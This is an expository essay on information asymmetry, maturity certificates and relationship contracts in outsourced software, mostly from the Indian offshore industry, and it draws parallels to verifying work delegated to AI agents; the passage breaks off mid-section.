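# Trust in outsourced software and professional services as a precedent for delegating work to AI agents

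## Why some purchased work cannot be fully checked

Outsourcing means paying another firm for work that an organization's own staff might otherwise do, such as writing software, running laboratory studies or preparing advice. The organization that pays, and that bears the consequences if the work is poor, is the client (in drug research, the sponsor), and the firm it pays is the vendor. Clients have for decades bought work they could not fully check, and they have developed contracts, certificates and working habits to cope. Companies now have the same difficulty when they delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction along the way.

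A retail chain might order a payroll system because nobody on its staff could build one. Before signing, it sees proposals, prices, a list of the vendor's earlier clients and perhaps a demonstration on invented data, but not which programmers will do the job or how many of the vendor's earlier projects went badly. During the work it gets progress reports and invoices. At delivery it can run test cases, such as an hourly worker, a night shift or an employee who resigns in the middle of a month. But nobody can test every combination of overtime rule, leave and back pay that will come up, and passing the tests is only weak evidence that the system will handle the other combinations correctly.

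Years later the tax law changes. An update that should take a week takes four months because the original programmers scattered the tax rules through sixty files. The delay is the first sign the chain gets of how the software was built, and it still can't easily tell whether a better vendor would have avoided it or whether payroll software is simply hard to change.

### Hidden quality and hidden effort

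Economists call the chain's problem information asymmetry, meaning that a vendor knows more than its client about the vendor's own skill, effort or results. One thing the client does not know, the vendor's quality, is already settled before anyone signs. George Akerlof analyzed this problem in 1970 as a "market for lemons". Suppose half the bidders would deliver a system worth $1 million to the chain, at a cost to themselves of $800,000, and the other half would deliver one worth $400,000, at a cost of $300,000. A chain that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $700,000. The better vendors would lose money at that price, so they stop bidding. Once the chain realizes this, it will offer no more than $400,000 and get the worse system, even though it and a better vendor would both have gained from a deal on the better one.

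The client also cannot see how much effort the vendor makes, because the vendor chooses it after signing. This problem is usually called moral hazard, and the obvious remedy is to pay for results. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on that year's economics award, to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains why this remedy has limits. Results depend partly on luck, so the harder it is to infer effort from them, the less pay should depend on them. Most jobs also include some tasks that are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect to teach independent thinking. Similarly, a payroll vendor paid for meeting a delivery date and passing a set of tests has little reason to keep the tax rules in one place.

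### Goods that buyers cannot judge even after use

Information asymmetry matters less when the buyer soon learns the quality of what they bought. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the standard classification. Clothes are search goods, which a buyer can inspect in the shop. Wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Dulleck and colleagues list software among the prime examples, along with medical treatment, repairs and a taxi ride in an unknown city.

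Economists use "credence good" in two slightly different ways. Some mean a purchase where the buyer can tell whether the problem went away but not whether they bought the right thing. Others mean any good whose qualities are expensive to judge after purchase, such as organic food. The payroll system partly fits both definitions, because the chain may never know whether it needed custom software at all, and it will never inspect most of the code. But anyone can look at the screens before paying, and a few months of use will show whether ordinary staff get the right pay. The term therefore describes some properties of a piece of work better than it describes the whole, and a client can do well on the properties it can see while learning nothing about the others.

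*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert seller can exploit such a buyer. Undertreatment is supplying too little, such as a payroll system without a safeguard it needed. Overtreatment is supplying more than the buyer needs, such as a custom calculation engine where a standard package would have done. Overcharging is billing for work that never happened. The paper's example of a defence is the advice drivers give one another to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk. The old part proves that the mechanic changed something, and a driver who understands engines can also see whether it was broken.

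That advice relies on verifiability, the economists' term for a buyer's ability to establish what the seller supplied. The other main protection is liability, which obliges the seller to supply something good enough to solve the problem. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, either is enough to keep sellers honest, provided that customers are alike and that getting diagnosis and repair from one expert is much cheaper than getting them from two.

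Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 people. Sellers learned whether each buyer needed the cheap or the expensive service, but buyers knew only the prices. The experiment covered all sixteen combinations of four conditions, each present or absent: liability, verifiability, the buyer's ability to recognize a seller from earlier rounds, and a choice among competing sellers. Liability had a large effect on efficiency, and verifiability had at best a small one. Reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but sellers who faced no liability still often provided less than the buyer needed.

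This result does not justify relying on strict liability clauses alone. The laboratory rules prevented sellers under liability from supplying insufficient quality. A real client has to notice the defect, trace it to the vendor and prove it, which is difficult for a buyer of credence goods. Reputation had a weak effect in the laboratory, but buyers there knew only their own history with a seller and could not ask other customers. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, found signs that reputation does shape contracts for custom software in India.

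### Contracts with gaps

Nobody can write a payroll system contract that deals with all of this by stating what the vendor must do in every circumstance. The chain does not know next year's tax law, and it will discover some of its own pay rules only when the programmers ask about them. Contracts for such work are therefore incomplete. According to the Nobel Prize account, Hart saw that a contract which cannot specify what the parties should do must instead specify who has the right to decide when they disagree. For the retail chain, it matters a great deal who decides whether a tax change is a correction, which the vendor pays for, or new work, which the chain pays for.

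Gaps in a contract cost money even in simple trades. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that the costs of adapting highway paving work after the contract was awarded averaged about ten percent of the winning bid. The share is probably higher for software, because a payroll system is harder to describe in advance than a stretch of road, but the estimate covers only paving.

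The form of payment determines who pays when the work turns out larger than planned. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor receives an agreed sum for a specified result and pays for any overrun. *16.202-1 Description* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that US federal agencies buy under, states that the strict version of this contract places on the contractor "maximum risk and full responsibility for all costs". Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for hours and expenses, and therefore for any overrun. FAR states that such a contract gives the contractor "no positive profit incentive" to control costs or use labor efficiently, so it requires the government to monitor the contractor's performance.

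Federal policy treats fixed-price contracts as the "default and preferred" choice under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Economic theory favors different contracts for different projects. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) shows that a buyer does better to reimburse costs when a project is complex, because every change to a fixed-price job requires a costly renegotiation. *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing* uses a contract model to show that fixed prices often suit simple software projects with short development times, while time-and-materials contracts work well for more complex ones if the client audits efficiently and effectively.

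Fixed-price and hourly contracts both require the client to check something, but what it has to check differs. A vendor on a fixed price saves money by cutting whatever the client will not notice, so the client needs to be able to judge the result. Under an hourly contract, the vendor earns more by working slowly, and the client needs to be able to judge whether the work required the hours billed.

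### Four practices for observing a vendor

Buyers of software, research and advice have relied mainly on four practices, and each gives the client a view of something different.

A maturity certificate rates the vendor's process. An outside appraiser examines how the vendor plans, reviews and tests its work, but does not test the payroll system itself. The appraiser then assigns a rating, for instance on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale from the Software Engineering Institute. The client can see the rating before signing a contract, when it has little else to go on.

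Under milestone acceptance, the client checks the deliverable against tests that both parties agreed on in advance. When the deliverable passes, the vendor gets paid or may start the next stage. How much the client learns depends entirely on how well it chose the tests, which the vendor also knows.

In relationship contracting, which researchers also call relational governance, a client and vendor work together repeatedly, settle problems jointly and develop shared norms alongside the written contract. The client sees how the vendor behaves when a deadline slips or a clause is ambiguous, and can withhold the next project if the vendor behaves badly. Such a relationship takes years to build, and it doesn't help with a vendor the client has never used.

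A client can employ an in-house review team to examine the work itself by reading the code, reanalyzing the data or following the consultants' argument back to its sources. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that customers who can make the diagnosis themselves may have no credence-good problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The comparison is only suggestive, since doctors may also differ from other patients in their health or their willingness to have surgery. The drawback of a review team is its price, because the client has to employ some of the expertise it went outside to buy.

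### The same difficulty with AI agents

AI agent work is work of this kind, such as software, research, analysis or customer service, that an AI agent does instead of, or alongside, a vendor's staff. The client may still be unable to judge what it is buying. The main difference is the pace. Suppose an agent writes in one afternoon a payroll module that would have taken a team of programmers a month. A reviewer at the retail chain could have read the team's code each Friday and objected early. The agent delivers the whole month's code at once, and the reviewer still needs four days to read it. The chain can either wait for the review, losing some of the speed it paid for, or accept code that no one has read.

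Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on this imbalance in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. As the gap widens, more tasks become cheap to delegate but too expensive to check. Each firm gains by using the unchecked output, and hidden defects accumulate. They also warn against having AI check AI, because systems with the same blind spots will approve each other's mistakes. The argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how fast the gap is growing. Much depends on whether better tests and monitoring tools, which they recommend investing in, can help people check more work per hour.

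*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument about hidden quality to networks in which AI agents hire other agents from public directories. An agent's listing names its skills but not how often it performs them correctly, so a careful provider and a careless one can publish the same listing. A wrong answer may be fluent and well organized, with no error message. Providers can also replace the underlying model without changing the listing, in which case a good track record belongs to a system that no longer does the work. Errors accumulate when agents work in sequence. If three agents in a row are each right 85 percent of the time, and nothing downstream repairs a mistake, the final result is right only about 61 percent of the time. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but the same arithmetic applies to human subcontracting.

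When an AI agent does the work, its operator's checking is the counterpart of a human professional's effort. In the model of *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), the firm that operates an agent chooses which underlying model to call and how much to spend on verifying the answers. Verification is costly, but the threat of losing future business makes it worthwhile for the operator. The paper thus gives a mathematical form of relationship contracting, which presumably works only if clients discover bad answers often enough for the threat to be real. Economists have also begun to study such markets by simulation. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) puts the language model GPT-5.1 in the roles of both expert and consumer, in the type of market that Dulleck and colleagues studied with human participants.

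Evidence on how the four practices perform in real purchases comes mostly from work done by people, in trades as different as offshore programming and drug trials. Asking the same questions about each case makes them comparable: what could the client observe, what faults did the practice catch, what did it miss, and who found the faults it missed? These may be found by the client, a rival, a regulator, a journalist or an employee whose pay was wrong. Who finds them matters because a client that learns of a defect from a newspaper had no working check of its own, whatever its contract provided for. When a practice finds no faults, only an independent check of the same work can show whether it missed some or there were none to find.

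## Maturity certificates for Indian software vendors

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) came out of American defence purchasing. In the 1980s the US Air Force was outsourcing more and more software development and had trouble choosing contractors. Carnegie Mellon University won the contract to set up the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) to address this, and in 1986 the SEI hired Watts Humphrey, IBM's former head of software development. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an investigation for the magazine CIO, reports Humphrey saying that all the Air Force's projects were in trouble no matter who was doing them. He therefore wanted to improve how contractors worked as well as how the Air Force chose them.

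The first version, in 1987, was a questionnaire, and contractors soon learned which answers earned a good rating. In 1991 the SEI replaced it with a detailed model of good practice and began to train and authorize lead appraisers, who visited firms to check whether they worked the way they claimed.

Arora and Asundi (1999), in *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development*, attribute the model's emphasis on process to the difficulty of measuring a complex program's quality. The assumption is that a firm with well-defined and documented processes produces a better product. The rest of this case depends on how far that assumption holds and whether the ratings clients saw reflected the firms' actual processes.

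### The five levels and the appraisal

Suppose the retail chain with the payroll system asks its vendor to change an overtime rule. What happens next depends on the vendor's level.

| Level | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| 1, initial | Whoever answers the phone edits the code. Whether anyone tests the change depends on that programmer. |
| 2, repeatable | The project manager logs the request, estimates its cost and tracks which version of the program contains the change. Another team at the same vendor may do all this differently. |
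| 3, defined | Every team follows one written process, and the vendor trains new staff in it. A colleague reviews the changed code before it goes out. |
| 4, managed | The vendor knows from its own records how many errors reviewers usually find in a change of this size. If they find far fewer, it looks into why. |
| 5, optimizing | The vendor uses those records to alter the process. If overtime errors keep coming from vague requests, it changes how all its teams take down requests. |

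A team at the computer company Bull HN in Phoenix used a practice that the table places at Level 4. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team's code inspectors found defects at only about half the usual rate on one project, which meant that either the code was unusually good or the inspectors were missing things. The team tested a small sample of modules, found nothing wrong, and skipped that stage of testing for the rest, saving a year and a half of one person's work. After more than a year of later testing, the known defects totaled 302, and all but eight had been found before testing began. Appraisers had rated the Phoenix site only at Level 2, so a level is at best a rough summary of what a given team can do.

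In an appraisal, the lead appraiser heads a team of usually three to seven people from inside the company. Over one to three weeks, they look for evidence that the company follows the model on a "representative" set of projects, typically 10 to 30 percent of the total, and interview managers and developers in confidence. Koch puts the cost of an appraisal at about $100,000 and the average time to climb from Level 1 to Level 5 at seven years. The work is awkward for the insiders, who have to report on their colleagues while their employer waits for a particular level. One appraiser found that managers had coached every developer on what to say, although the company would have got its level without the coaching, and he had to start naming his interviewees only minutes before he saw them.

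### Why Indian vendors wanted a rating

*To CMM or Not to CMM?* (Gao and Gopal, 2007) cites a 2003 count in which 50 of the world's 70 Level 5 firms were Indian. These firms sold mostly to clients in the United States and Europe, who could not easily visit them or judge their references. An official of NASSCOM, the Indian software trade association, told Arora and Asundi that many companies looking to outsource asked for a list of the 20 or 25 largest vendors plus every vendor with a quality certificate. A certificate could therefore get a small firm onto the list. The manager of one small firm in Bangalore, which had no American office, said that a firm could develop software over the net but could not sell confidence that way unless it was already well known.

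Many vendors began with ISO 9001, a quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization that applies to any industry. It requires a firm to document its processes and show an outside auditor that it follows them, but lets the firm choose the processes. A manager at a large firm in Delhi pointed out that a firm could meet the standard and still consistently produce low-quality products. Industry experts placed ISO 9001 at roughly Level 2 of the CMM. NASSCOM counted 16 certified Indian software firms in 1994–95 and 89 in 1997–98, and the Indian government encouraged the trend with subsidies and licences. Vendors then sought the CMM's higher levels to stand out.

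### When a certificate separates good vendors from poor ones

The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973, with college degrees as his example, when such a credential carries information. A client can infer quality from a certificate if getting one pays good vendors and does not pay poor ones:

cost to a good vendor < gain from the certificate < cost to a poor vendor

A good vendor here is one that already works in an orderly way and has little to change, while a poor one has to rebuild how it runs projects and perhaps replace some of its managers.

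Herbsleb and colleagues found that organizations spent a median of $1,375 per engineer per year on improving their processes. The median comes from only five organizations, which ranged from $490 to $2,004. Gao and Gopal cite this much-quoted figure as the median cost of moving from Level 2 to Level 3, but it is the running cost of the improvement work, not the price of a certificate.

A good vendor with 200 engineers spends $1,375 per engineer a year for two years on certification, or $550,000 in total. Suppose a poor vendor of the same size would have to spend twice as much per engineer a year for four years, or $2.2 million. If the certificate then brings in $1 million of extra profit, the good vendor gains $450,000, while the poor one would lose $1.2 million by trying. Only the good vendor gets certified, so a client who knows nothing else about the two can choose correctly.

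This can fail in two ways. First, suppose clients start requiring a certificate, which makes it worth $3 million to a vendor. The poor vendor then gains $800,000 by getting certified, so both vendors do. Clients learn less from the certificate than they did when they only preferred it, though they may still get better software if the poor vendor really did rebuild its processes. Second, the poor vendor may find an appraiser who will award the level without the improvements. Its cost then falls from $2.2 million to near the $100,000 fee, so it profits from certification anyway.

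The condition also doesn't determine which quality sets certified vendors apart. A vendor may find it easy to keep orderly records and still be bad at design.

### Certified vendors won more business

Arora and Asundi tried to determine whether certification improves a vendor's software or mainly reassures clients who don't know the vendor. Their data covered 95 Indian software firms, which together earned over 60 percent of the industry's revenue in 1997. About half had ISO 9001 certificates. A software service firm's revenue is roughly its number of programmers times the rate clients pay for each. Better software should raise that rate, while reassurance should mainly help the firm win more contracts and hire more programmers, with the rate staying much the same.

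The second pattern fits Arora and Asundi's results better. The median firm had 200 software staff and revenue of $3.1 million. Each additional year with a certificate was associated with about 62 more staff and $1.4 million more revenue, but had almost no direct effect on the rate. Rates rose somewhat as firms grew, perhaps because large firms could take on more complex projects. When Arora and Asundi corrected for the fact that firms choose whether to get certified, the estimates rose to 117 more staff and $3.4 million more revenue. That would mean a single year of certification more than doubled the median firm's revenue, and they note that the effects are larger than they expected. The correction relied on whether a firm was publicly traded and whether it was founded after 1992. Either might affect growth for reasons unrelated to certificates, so the size of the effect is less believable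 than its direction.

In interviews, Indian managers said quality was very important but conceded that clients rarely agreed to higher rates for it. American clients, when pressed, confirmed this. One consultant who audited firms for certification said it got them a "foot in the door". The Indian firms had arranged the client interviews, so these clients were presumably on good terms with their vendors.

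Gao and Gopal followed 66 Indian vendors from 1997 to 2002, so they could compare the same firm before and after it reached CMM Level 3. The vendors accounted for about 65 percent of India's IT services exports. Firms were more likely to get certified if they had lower operating costs, exported more, or had competitors that were already certified. The cost result is what the signalling condition predicts if low operating costs are a sign of good management.

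Exports rose after certification. In the most cautious version of the analysis, the increase is about a quarter, assuming the export figures are logarithms, and it is only weakly significant. Nearly all the gain came in the first year, and the further effect in the second year was too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern would be expected if certification mainly gave clients new information, because they need to learn only once that a vendor has reached Level 3. If certification had steadily improved the work, the gains would more likely have kept growing.

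The evidence on costs is weaker. Operating costs averaged about 85 percent of sales, and certification lowered that share by four to seven percentage points in two of the three versions of the analysis. The effect disappeared when Gao and Gopal adjusted for differences between firms that seek certification and firms that don't, although they could run that check on only 38 firms. The later journal version, *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, reports higher exports and no effect on the firms' cost structure. The certified firms may still have saved money by changing how they worked. A firm usually follows the new process for some time before its appraisal, so some of the savings could have come too early to show up as an effect of the certificate.

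A certificate that works by distinguishing a vendor should lose value as others acquire it. *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling* (Gao, Gopal and Agarwal, 2010) found that certification raised an Indian software vendor's exports more when few of its competitors had it, and when the vendor was located away from clusters of other software firms. In 2004 the head of IT at the insurer Guardian Life told Koch that Level 5 had stopped being a differentiator and become "a condition of getting into the game". He would still consider a start-up at Level 3 or 4, but it would have to work harder to convince him. Clients in that market could therefore learn little from a certificate, even though vendors had a strong reason to hold one.

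### Whether they delivered better software

Export figures cannot show whether the software improved, and Gao and Gopal acknowledge that they had no separate measure of quality. Most studies that do measure it look inside a single company. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter's *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (2000) examined 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products developed at higher maturity levels had fewer defects. The reviews and documents required at those levels took extra effort, but the firm saved more by having fewer mistakes to fix. On balance, the products took less effort and were finished sooner.

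A client may gain little from fewer defects if the serious ones remain, such as those that stop the payroll. Hewlett-Packard cut its defects per line of code by a factor of six over nine years, but reduced critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) studied this question using records of 7,545 defects from a single inventory system of 7.7 million lines. One company developed the system for one customer over twenty years, and rose from Level 1 to Level 5 in that time. Because the customer and the system stayed the same, the comparison avoids many of the usual differences between projects.

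Severe defects declined faster than minor ones. During development, each additional maturity level lowered the chance that a given defect was severe by about 2.7 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. The effect was stronger for defects that users found once the system was running. The benefit was larger for big or complex projects and smaller where the requirements were vague. This last result matters to clients because even a vendor with an excellent process can build the wrong thing if the client hasn't worked out what it needs.

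Herbsleb and colleagues reported even more favourable results across companies. The organizations in their study cut the defects that customers reported after release by 10 to 94 percent a year, with a median of 39 percent, and got back $4.00 to $8.80 for each dollar they spent on process improvement. But the SEI, which created the CMM, ran the study, and all the organizations in it had had good experiences with the CMM. Herbsleb and colleagues offer the numbers as a sign of what is possible in a favourable setting. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four Level 5 organizations and found that most of the factors that usually influence effort, quality and schedule had less effect there. This suggests that mature vendors are more predictable, though the sample included no projects from lower levels for comparison.

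A survey of 89 applications by Reasoning, an automated software inspection company, seems to contradict all this. On average, it found no fewer defects in code from companies that reported a CMM level than in code from other companies. Those that reported Level 5 had the highest defect rate. But when Reasoning sent the code back for repair and tested it again, only the code from the CMM companies had improved.

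The results probably differ because the companies in the Reasoning survey reported their own levels, while in the twenty-year study teams from outside the development site carried out every appraisal and the customer audited the defect records. The twenty-year study therefore measures what a disciplined process does for software, and the survey comes closer to measuring what a client gets by choosing a vendor on its claimed level. Both can be right if many companies claimed levels that their practices did not support.

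Poor quality also cost clients less in the 1990s than one might expect, which helps explain why few would pay extra for a certified vendor. According to Arora and Asundi, the projects that went to India were mostly small and technically simple. The client usually wrote the requirements and the high-level design, where mistakes are most expensive, and ran its own acceptance tests at the end, when coding errors are comparatively easy to find. Many of these clients therefore had a second check on the work, and the certificate mattered mainly for getting onto the list of bidders.

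### How vendors and appraisers abused the ratings

Koch found four kinds of abuse. The most common was to present the rating of one part of a company as the rating of the whole, though an SEI official assured him that nobody did this. A quick search of news databases turned up four large vendors, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar, that advertised "enterprise CMM 5" without saying which projects had been assessed. Every services company he interviewed made a company-wide claim based on assessments of 10 to 30 percent of its projects.

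The vendors argued that a sample of a company's projects should represent the rest, because it must use one common process from Level 3 upwards. This is reasonable for a stable company with good training, but some Indian vendors were adding 50 or 60 developers a week, and others had bought companies that no appraiser had ever visited.

Ratings also never expired. A company could keep claiming a level even after it had changed greatly, though most experts thought an appraisal more than two years old was out of date. ISO 9001, by contrast, required a firm to pass another outside audit to keep its certificate. The developer in the twenty-year study had itself reappraised about every two years. It fell from Level 3 to Level 2 in the thirteenth year and recovered in the next. A company that skipped such reappraisals would not have known its level had fallen, and would have kept advertising Level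 3 to clients.

Some appraisers sold maturity levels to companies that had not earned them. One lead appraiser described a meeting in the early 1990s with an executive who wanted to qualify for defence contracts and asked, "How much for a Level 2?" His company was plainly at Level 1. She walked out, but a second appraiser stayed, and the company got its rating. Another appraiser said that consulting firms in China promised their clients a level and then expected him to award it. The SEI acknowledged only one recent case of revoking an appraiser's licence for an improper rating. Since it did not monitor what companies claimed, it could not know how many other cases there were.

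Few clients asked for proof. The head of ICICI Infotech, an Indian vendor that claimed Level 5, said that fewer than one customer in ten did. Some vendors had invented their ratings. In 2003, a Chicago company hired an offshore firm that claimed Level 4 but had never had an appraisal. A suspicious client couldn't check with the SEI, which kept records of appraisals but refused to say which companies were in them. The client could ask the vendor for the appraiser's final report, but these reports had no standard format, and one appraiser complained that companies pressed her to reduce hers to a few vague slides.

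Clients therefore found the faults themselves, after signing contracts. Rick Harris, who ran application development at OnStar, the General Motors subsidiary for in-car communications, had a Level 5 vendor whose manager did not know how to write a software test plan. Harris's staff had to teach the manager. They also discovered that the vendor was far behind on a project and had not told anyone, though tracking a schedule is a Level 2 skill. Some of Harris's other vendors lived up to their ratings, but others did not. A client could have reduced the risk by asking which projects the appraiser had looked at, how long ago, and whether the managers of those projects would work on the client's project.

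### What the CMMI rules changed

The SEI was by then replacing the CMM with a broader model, CMM Integration (CMMI), and planned to retire the original in December 2005. Under the new rules, appraisers needed more training, and the SEI reviewed each appraisal for irregularities. The appraiser also had to file a disclosure statement listing the projects and parts of the organization that the appraisal covered, and who took part. The statement addressed the company-wide claims, but the vendor did not have to show it to anyone. Later CMMI rules made ratings expire after three years.

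The SEI would not go further and police what vendors advertised. Its officials said it was a research and development group, and Humphrey doubted a governing body would solve much, because clients would still have to check vendors themselves. Under the rules, vendors also still chose and paid their appraisers, the arrangement that had made the executive's question possible. They could even use a lead appraiser from their own staff.

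### Who pays the certifier

The best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment there. Some plants, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. The experiment assigned each of the others an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

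Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, though true emissions were often above it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was in violation. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the threat of a repeat measurement. Repeat measurement would be harder to copy for software. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare two numbers, but a second appraiser who disagrees about whether a vendor is at Level 3 or Level 4 may just have a different opinion. Random assignment and central payment would transfer more easily, but someone would have to run the fund and require vendors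 to use it. Gujarat had a regulator with that power, whereas the overseas clients of Indian software firms had only the SEI, which did not want that role.

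## Repeat business and relationship contracts in offshore software

A maturity certificate helps a client choose among vendors it has never worked with. After a first project, the client can also rely on the vendor's wish to win the next one. Economists call such arrangements *relational contracts*. *Relational contracts and development*, a review of research on trade in developing and international markets, defines them as informal arrangements "sustained by the value of future interactions".

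Clients of Indian vendors had particular reason to rely on future business, because going to court was slow. Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, reproduces a World Bank ranking that put India among the ten hardest of 178 countries in which to enforce a contract. Enforcement took an average of 1,047 days across South Asia. Olken warns that academic research only weakly supports the idea that poor countries are generally worse at enforcing contracts. Even a fast court would have trouble with a late software project, since each side can blame the other for the delay.

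### When the next project keeps a vendor honest

Olken explains the logic with a model that Jean Tirole published in 1996. In each period the client pays a price p for a piece of work. Good work costs the vendor G, and bad work costs it nothing. The client can tell whether the work is good but cannot prove it to a judge. If the work is ever bad, the client never again pays this vendor for good work. In each period there is also a chance λ that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason, such as a merger.

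A vendor that always does good work earns p − G each time. The chance that the relationship survives to a second project is 1 − λ, to a third (1 − λ)², and so on. The vendor's expected profit over the whole relationship is therefore

(p − G) × [1 + (1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + …] = (p − G)/λ

A vendor that does bad work keeps the whole price p once and earns nothing afterwards. It stays honest if

(p − G)/λ ≥ p

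Suppose the retail chain pays its payroll vendor $100,000 for each yearly update, and a careful update costs the vendor $60,000. With p = 100 and G = 60, the condition is 40/λ ≥ 100, so λ, the chance of the relationship ending, can be at most 0.4. If it is higher, the vendor earns more by taking the $100,000 and doing the job badly.

The chain could also keep the vendor honest by paying more. Rearranging the condition shows that the lowest price that works is G/(1 − λ), which rises as the relationship becomes less secure. The last column of the table does not assume that the chain notices all bad work.

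| Chance that the relationship ends after each update | Average number of updates | Lowest price at which careful work pays | Share of bad updates the chain must notice if it pays $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $67,000 | 17% |
| 20% | 5 | $75,000 | 38% |
| 40% | 2.5 | $100,000 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | $120,000 | Even 100% is not enough |

In the first row, a vendor that cuts corners saves $60,000. If the chain notices, the vendor loses future profits worth $360,000, which is a 90 percent chance of continuing times the $400,000 it would then expect to earn. The threat of losing that business keeps the vendor honest as long as the chain notices at least one bad update in six. A client in a long relationship can therefore miss most bad work and still have an honest vendor, but not if it misses nearly all of it. Some defects stay hidden for years, like the tax rules that the payroll programmers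 scattered through sixty files, so the vendor risks little by leaving them in, however much it values the next update.

The threat also fails when the vendor knows that a project is the last one, because it can save $60,000 by doing the work badly without losing any future profit. If both sides know from the start that the fifth update will be the last, the threat fails for all five. The vendor will do the fifth badly whatever happens, so it has nothing to lose by doing the fourth badly, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The threat therefore works only if the relationship has no known end date.

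The threat is also weaker when the vendor has other customers. In the model, a vendor earns nothing after the client drops it, but a busy vendor can move its programmers to another client's project. If new work would replace three quarters of the lost profit, being dropped in the first row costs the vendor only $90,000, and the chain would have to notice two out of every three bad updates.

But other customers can also make a vendor more careful if they talk to each other. In another version of the model, a client meets a new vendor each time and has some chance of learning about its past bad work. If that chance is high enough, vendors may do good work even for clients they will never see again. Olken's historical example is the Maghribi traders, a network of Jewish merchants who shared information about the people they dealt with, so anyone who cheated one trader lost the business of the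 whole network.

Where clients have little information about vendors, a new vendor has to earn trust by taking a loss at the start, which it recovers through higher prices later. In the model, some vendors are dishonest by nature and always do bad work. A client can screen them out by paying nothing for the first job, because only a vendor that expects a long and profitable relationship would do that job well.

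### Who paid when an Indian project ran over

Nobody knows how hard a custom software project is until the vendor has started on it. Banerjee and Duflo built a model of the Indian industry around this problem. In the model, some vendors are more inclined to overrun than others, and the contract does not adequately protect the client because the two sides can dispute whose fault an overrun was. The client can punish an overrun by taking its next project elsewhere. It can also insist on a fixed price, but the vendor then bears even the risks it cannot control, and the client is tempted to take advantage, for instance by describing a new request as the correction of a mistake. Vendors therefore prefer time-and-materials contracts, but a client will agree to one only if the vendor has a good reputation.

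If this is right, hourly contracts should be more common when a client returns to a vendor it has used before, and when a vendor works for its own parent company. They should also be more common among older vendors, since a vendor that keeps letting clients down gets no repeat business and eventually closes.

Banerjee and Duflo tested these predictions with a survey of 125 Indian software firms about 230 projects. They classed each contract as fixed-price, mixed or time-and-materials, and recorded the size of any overrun and how much of it the vendor paid for. Their signs of reputation were the vendor's age, whether the client had hired it before, whether it had an ISO 9001 certificate, and whether the project was internal to a larger company. Both the original contracts and the final division of the bill varied with such characteristics, even after they adjusted for other differences between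 projects, clients and firms.

In the results that Olken reproduces, only some of these signs of reputation were statistically significant. Each significant one was associated with a difference of at least 15 percentage points in the vendor's share of the overrun, or at least $30,000 on a $200,000 overrun. Age, repeat business and certification had no significant relationship with the size of the overrun itself.

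So reputation seems to have affected who paid for an overrun more than whether one happened. Trusted vendors may be better at keeping to a budget, but they also get more hourly contracts, which give them less reason to, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The answers came from the vendors, who may tend to remember an overrun as the client's fault. The study was about costs, so it doesn't show whether trusted vendors wrote better software.

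In an online marketplace, a client can hire a stranger based on ratings. *An Empirical Study of Online Software Outsourcing* modelled how clients in one such marketplace chose among the vendors bidding for their projects. A vendor's online reputation helped it win fixed-price contracts but made no significant difference for hourly ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if clients need trust mainly when they will have to pay for overruns. Perhaps reputation matters less in hourly contracts because the client can stop after a few days and lose little, whereas a client who has agreed a fixed price finds out what it bought only at the end.

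### Profit and quality under each type of contract

*The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, by Gopal and Koka, gives the most detailed comparison of the two contract types. It uses the records of a single vendor, a software firm in Bangalore with about 5,000 employees. From a random sample of 120 projects the firm had completed over two years, Gopal and Koka obtained full data on 105. Of these, 61 had fixed-price contracts and 44 had time-and-materials contracts.

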